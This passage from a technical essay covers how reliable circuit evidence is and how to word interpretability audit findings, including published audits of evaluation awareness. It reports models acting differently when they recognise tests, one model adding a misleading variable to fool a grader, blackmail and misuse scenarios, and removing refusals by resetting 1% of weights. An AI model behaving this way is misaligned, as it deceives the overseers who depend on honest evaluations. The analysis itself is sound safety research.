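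The near tie concerns only the order of the heads, and an order can be useful even when the sum of the separate effects badly misstates the joint effect. It is also weak evidence about backups, because removing a few upstream heads can stop a behaviour without showing which later heads could have replaced one another. Neither method was close to perfect, so both may have missed better circuits. The methods also differed in ways the averages don't show. JuntaLearner's worst specificity was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for single removals. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the tasks combined, JuntaLearner did better than every attribution baseline on all three tests.

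Which method does better also depends on the test. Matryoshka Attribution had higher faithfulness than the JuntaLearner default in eight of the fifteen pairs, but the default did better on removal in twelve pairs and on specificity in thirteen.

### Stability across prompts and methods

Systematic testing of circuit evidence began with two papers from 2024. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders) found that small changes to the ablation procedure can change a circuit's faithfulness. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues) proposed statistical tests of whether a given circuit is sufficient, necessary and minimal. Researchers have since studied whether they would find the same circuit again.

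*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. Even the exact effect of a single connection varied across prompts in GPT-2 small, with a standard deviation often near half its mean. For attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then repeated the search for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on the IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than tasks. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model gave different answers.

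| What changed between searches | Average overlap (Jaccard) | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts, resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| The dataset, drawn afresh from a wider set | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| The wording of the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of the same size share about 72% of their connections if their overlap is 0.561, and about 89% if it is 0.8. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. The rows are not fully comparable because the rewording test did not include subject–verb agreement.

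Changing the analysis settings could matter even more. On Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of seven settings gave circuits with almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but one of those six circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. The circuits for IOI also differed, but they failed to match the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work.

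*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested many more settings on IOI in GPT-2 small. The preregistered grid had 18,480 combinations of search method, ablation, corrupted text, output measure, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed, all taken from published code. One of the seven search methods failed to run, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. A fixed program described each circuit by its size and by whether early, middle or late layers dominated it, and these descriptions differed for 73% of pairs.

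Circuit size explains much of this disagreement. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, and a circuit of one size can overlap with one of the other by at most 0.1%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the dominant layers, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The search therefore found some real structure, but not enough for two analysts with different but defensible settings to agree reliably.

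No single choice solved the problem. Fixing the output measure helped most, but still left 59% of the full statements in disagreement.

### Several equally good circuits

Different circuits for the same behaviour may be estimates of one mechanism made from too few prompts, or they may all be equally good. More data would help only in the first case. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied the second case in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's output perfectly. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logic gates in 536 ways.

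Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several functions at once had fewer. Keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one. It is unclear how far these counts apply to language models, which learn many tasks and can't dedicate so many neurons to one. The test also covered only sufficiency.

Adding the removal test rules out many alternative circuits. If restoring a component never lowers v, any two circuits that pass both tests must share a component, as {U, P} and {U, B} share U. If they shared none, removing one would leave the other intact and still enough for the behaviour, so neither would be needed. The shared part is often a safer finding than either circuit. However, restoring a component can lower v in real models, as it does with the negative name movers.

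Different circuits might also carry out the same computation. According to Mahale, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues found this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) when they changed the statistics of the prompts but kept the task the same. Mahale argues that a shared computation does not explain the IOI results, because knowing which prompts one circuit got right gave almost no information about which ones another got right. That argument is weaker for the smallest circuits, which were right only about half the time. Two circuits whose answers are mostly down to chance will not agree much, even if they contain parts of the same mechanism.

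Whether uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. To disable a behaviour, it is enough to find one set of components whose removal works, even if removing another set would work too. But anyone who claims to have found the mechanism has to explain why the other circuits are not equally good candidates.

### Controls

The first control is to test the circuit on prompts that were not used to find it. New sentences from the same template test for overfitting to particular words, while new templates test whether the circuit handles the behaviour in more than one format. Researchers should report which kind they used.

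The second is a comparison with random sets. If m of M random sets do at least as much damage as the circuit, the p-value is

p = (m + 1) / (M + 1).

With 99 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The random sets should match the circuit in size, component type and layer. Ablating only the first MLP block of GPT-2 small destroys performance on every task that Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested, so random sets that include it would make almost any circuit of late attention heads look unimportant.

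Outperforming random sets is still an easy test to pass, because most components do little on any one task. In a second experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals changed almost nothing. This showed that the neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed rather than information about a particular city, which the comparison with random neurons could not have revealed.

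The third control is a confidence interval over prompts. Suppose removing a circuit changes 64 of 200 answers from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 30 points, with a 95% interval of about 23 to 37. For the faithfulness and removal ratios, the researcher should resample prompts and recompute the ratio each time, because the numerator and denominator vary together. To compare two circuits, it is better to resample the difference between them on the same prompts than to check whether their separate intervals overlap.

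Such an interval treats the circuit as fixed, as do the tests by Shi and colleagues. To include uncertainty about which circuit the search would find, the researcher has to repeat the search on each resample of the training prompts and score every resulting circuit on the same held-out prompts. If the circuits differ but their scores are stable, the evidence for the size of the effect is stronger than the evidence for any particular list of components.

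## Writing an audit finding that the evidence supports

People who rely on an audit finding, such as regulators and customers, rarely see the scores behind it. The auditor therefore has to state in the finding what was removed, how much the behaviour changed and which possibilities remain open.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an auditor suspects that a shopping assistant favours a sponsor's product over a better one. The auditor measures this preference as the sponsored product's logit minus the better product's, averaged over 200 prompts not used to find the circuit. The average is 4 in the intact model and 0 when the auditor ablates every candidate head. A search returns a proposed circuit of ten heads, and conditional co-ablation then finds six backups.

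| Score | Ten heads | Ten heads and six backups |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.92 | Not measured |
| Removal score | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Mean damage to five other tasks | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Specificity score | 0.30 | 0.48 |

With only the ten heads in the circuit intact, the preference is 3.68 logits. Ablating those heads in the full model still leaves a preference of 2.6 logits, which would make the sponsored product about 13 times as probable as the better one. Both results are possible because other heads can have the same effect. Ablating everything outside the circuit removes 8% of the full model's preference, ablating the circuit removes 35%, and ablating both removes all of it, including the 57% that neither ablation removes alone.

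| Result | Strongest finding it supports | Stronger wording it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heads, faithfulness 0.92 | With all other candidate heads ablated, these ten kept 92% of the preference on the test prompts | The preference is located in these ten heads |
| Ten heads, removal score 0.35 | Ablating the ten heads reduced the preference by 35% | Disabling the ten heads stops the preference |
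| Ten heads, damage 0.05 | Ablating them did little damage, on average, to five other tasks | The ten heads do nothing else |
| Sixteen heads, removal score 0.88 | Ablating all sixteen reduced the preference by 88% | The model has no other way to produce the preference |
| Sixteen heads, damage 0.40 | The same ablation did substantial damage to the other tasks | An operator can safely remove the sixteen heads |
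| Specificity score up from 0.30 to 0.48 | Adding the backups increased removal by more than it increased damage | The sixteen heads are more specific to the preference than the ten |

The last row is the easiest to misread. The specificity score rises by 0.18 because removal increases by 0.53 and damage by 0.35. But damage is one-seventh of removal for the ten heads and almost half for the sixteen. The score also weights damage and removal equally. If damage counted double, the ten heads would score 0.25 and the sixteen 0.08. The auditor should therefore report removal and damage separately.

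The average also doesn't show how the damage is spread across tasks. A mean loss of 0.40 over five tasks could be a loss of 0.40 on each, or the complete loss of two tasks and no change in the other three. With this much damage, part of the 0.88 may come from general harm to the model. To check, the auditor can find random sets of heads whose ablation damages the other tasks equally, and measure how much of the preference each ablation removes.

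Even a removal score of 0.88 leaves a preference of 0.48 logits, which would make the sponsored product about 1.6 times as probable as the better one. To claim that the ablation disables the behaviour, the auditor needs a threshold chosen in advance and a count of the assistant's actual recommendations.

A finding that stays within this evidence could read as follows.

> On 200 new shopping prompts, ablating sixteen attention heads reduced the model's average preference for the sponsored product by 88%. Ablating only ten of them reduced it by 35%, because the other six partly compensated. Ablating all sixteen also substantially damaged performance on five other tasks. The auditors did not search for backups to the sixteen heads. These results apply to this version of the model and this method of ablation.

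### Matching the finding to the evidence

The original four claims about a circuit lead to different findings. The weaker finding that a part influences the behaviour often takes an auditor much less work to support.

| Finding | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This part influences the behaviour | Changing the part alters the behaviour more than matched control changes do | Control changes of the same strength have the same effect |
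| These parts are enough on these prompts | Faithfulness close to 1 on prompts not used in the search | The parts fail on other prompts of the same kind |
| Removing these parts disables it | The behaviour falls below a threshold set in advance, on prompts chosen to bring it out | The behaviour returns above the threshold while the parts are still missing |
| Nothing else produces it | Removal disables the behaviour, and a search for alternative routes finds none | Any other set of parts produces the behaviour |

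The last finding needs a search because it rules out every alternative, including ones that are inactive in the intact model. No search can cover every set of heads, so the auditor should describe the search and report that the search found no other route.

New prompts can still reveal a route to the behaviour that works after the ablation. For example, a test written in English will not reveal a route that responds only to requests in another language. If the behaviour never occurs on 200 randomly chosen prompts after the ablation, its true rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence, or up to 15,000 cases in a million conversations. The test does not limit the possible rate on other kinds of prompt.

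Further training can also make the finding false. It might strengthen the route responsible for the remaining 12% of the preference, or build a new one. Li and Subramani found that circuits changed during the original training of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. Different prompts for the same task shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens, and fewer after that.

### Published audits that suppress internal features

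The clearest published examples come from system cards, the reports that developers release with new models. These examples concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its test results may not predict its behaviour in use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes experiments that inhibited directions in the model's activations associated with this recognition. Some directions were learned features. Others were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real scenario. In 2026, Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 and on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

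| Model | Directions inhibited | Controls | Result | Finding supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ten learned features and four differences between paired prompts | Ten random features | On 100 prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, misaligned actions rose from 0 to at most 8–9%, and stayed at 0 with the random features | Some of these directions influence behaviour on this test |
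| Claude Opus 4.6 | Four differences between paired prompts | Differences between neutral sentences, such as a train arriving or leaving | One direction moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations, and the controls had much smaller effects | That direction influences behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Three differences between paired prompts | Differences between neutral sentences | Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, again mostly cooperation with misuse, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception | The directions influence cooperation with misuse in that version |

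Ablating a direction removes whatever the model has written along it, while inhibition subtracts a fixed amount. If the model has written 2 units and the researchers subtract 5, the result is −3. In one Sonnet 4.5 experiment, Anthropic describes this as steering the model away from the idea of a test and towards the idea of a conversation with a user. The experiment shows the effect of that steering, but it does not measure how much of the model's normal good behaviour comes from recognising tests.

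The Sonnet 4.5 controls make it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have produced the misaligned actions. They are less informative about the four paired-prompt directions, because Anthropic matched the size of the random features only to the learned features. Anthropic adjusted the strength by hand to make the effects as visible as possible without garbling the output. The 8–9% figure is the largest result from fourteen directions, so it probably overstates that direction's effect. Most of the others gave 0% or 1–5%.

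*SteerCheck* (2026), a protocol for audits that use steering, guards against this kind of tuning. Researchers fix the steering strength on neutral prompts, without looking at the behaviour they want to measure. They also test directions whose overlap with the target is known, and report how much overlap the audit can detect. In the two later audits, Anthropic moved towards the first practice by using one strength throughout, roughly the highest that kept garbled or unusual output negligible.

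The effect also varied from test to test. When Anthropic inhibited the same kinds of direction in Sonnet 4.5 on 50 research-sabotage prompts, the number of misaligned actions rose from zero to one or a few. On a test about financial crimes, it stayed at zero. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to inhibition than the final model, so a finding like this may not hold after further training.

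#### When nothing changes

Anthropic took the cases where inhibition had no effect as a good sign that Sonnet 4.5 is "genuinely fairly aligned". That inference is weaker than the finding that awareness influenced the model's behaviour, because it assumes that inhibition removed most of the awareness.

The assumption matters for Opus 4.6, whose misaligned behaviour stayed near zero in three agentic tests, including one that gave it an opportunity for blackmail. On the blackmail test, Anthropic also looked for unspoken awareness using an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Inhibition nearly eliminated spoken awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly high. The test therefore can't show how Opus 4.6 would act if it believed the scenario was real.

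Redundancy could have the same effect. These audits report results from inhibiting one direction at a time. If either of two internal signals is enough for the model to recognise a test, inhibiting one will change little, just as ablating P alone changes nothing in the three-component game. Inhibiting several directions together would test for this, although the larger disturbance would need new controls.

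An increase in misbehaviour can also have more than one explanation. Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse, in which case the model would also wonder about this in real use. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic raises the possibility that the intervention impaired the model's reasoning in one example in which it deleted incriminating files. The finding that a direction influences behaviour holds under any of these explanations, but a finding about what the model would do when it believes nobody is testing it does not hold under all of them.

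#### Reading activations without changing them

Other audits only read the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one model describes an activation in words and a second reconstructs the activation from the description. In an audit, this method revealed cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so, and the researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

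Information read from a model's activations can support a finding that the information is present, but not that it influences behaviour. Anthropic follows this distinction for Mythos Preview. In one training example, the model used macros against instructions and added an unused variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. The descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading a grader, but Anthropic states that it did not test whether those activations had a causal effect.

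In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts score 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, a level meant for cases where awareness shapes a choice. In November 2026, cheema (2026) criticised the card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* for offering little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour. A judge's reading of the activations can suggest an effect, but measuring it requires an intervention or a comparison between prompts.

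Anthropic ran all of these interventions on its own models. An outside evaluator would need access to the activations to repeat them, and without it may have to withhold a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. The paper also repeats a warning that prompt format can distort the results of probes for this awareness, so access to activations would not be enough by itself.

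### Refusal and 1% of a model's weights

Arora and colleagues also applied Matryoshka Attribution to the changes that training makes to a model's weights. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was trained from a base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They found that resetting about 1% of its weights to their base-model values was enough to remove its refusals while preserving its capabilities. This worked about as well as methods that could change every weight.

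The result supports a finding that a particular change disables refusal in this model. It also supports a warning that someone who can edit the weights may be able to remove refusals with a limited change, so a developer should not treat refusals as a secure barrier.

The result does not show that refusal is located in 1% of the model. In a model with 8 billion weights, 1% is about 80 million, and they may depend on the rest of the network to recognise a harmful request. The search looked for one set that works, so other sets might work as well. The result also does not show that the model has lost the ability to refuse, since further training could bring refusals back.

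### How much an auditor needs to locate

Some researchers hold that an auditor needs only a reliable intervention effect. The best argument for this view is that decisions depend on the effect. An operator who plans to disable sixteen heads needs to know how the altered model behaves and what else it loses, and the auditor can measure both directly. Several circuits may fit the same behaviour equally well, so an auditor who waited to identify the true mechanism might never report anything. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments gave useful evidence that awareness of testing affects some results, without showing how.

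Arora and colleagues give this view some theoretical support. They argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to their method, because the user specifies the desired outcome and the method optimises for it directly. An auditor interested in refusals can search for the change that affects them without first calculating general-purpose importance scores.

Others hold that partial localisation gives false assurance, because readers may assume that monitoring or removing the named parts controls the behaviour. In the worked example, the ten heads have high faithfulness and removing them does little damage elsewhere, so they look like a safe place to intervene, but 65% of the preference remains without them. The prompts used to measure an effect may also omit the cases that matter most, especially if someone is looking for ways around a safeguard.

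Li and Subramani question model editing and safety interventions that assume each behaviour has its own circuit, because their circuits of heads and MLP blocks had poor specificity. The weakness of neuron circuits is that they vary between prompts. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least three-quarters of a task's prompts made up less than 2% of each prompt's circuit. An intervention on a neuron circuit could therefore work well on average and still miss the neurons that the model uses on a particular prompt.

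The two views conflict mainly over reassuring findings. One successful intervention is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, even if nobody knows where the behaviour is located, but successful removals can't show that a behaviour will never return, however many there are. An auditor can recommend a removal based on its measured effect, provided the auditor doesn't claim to have located the behaviour and the operator repeats the tests whenever the model or its use changes.
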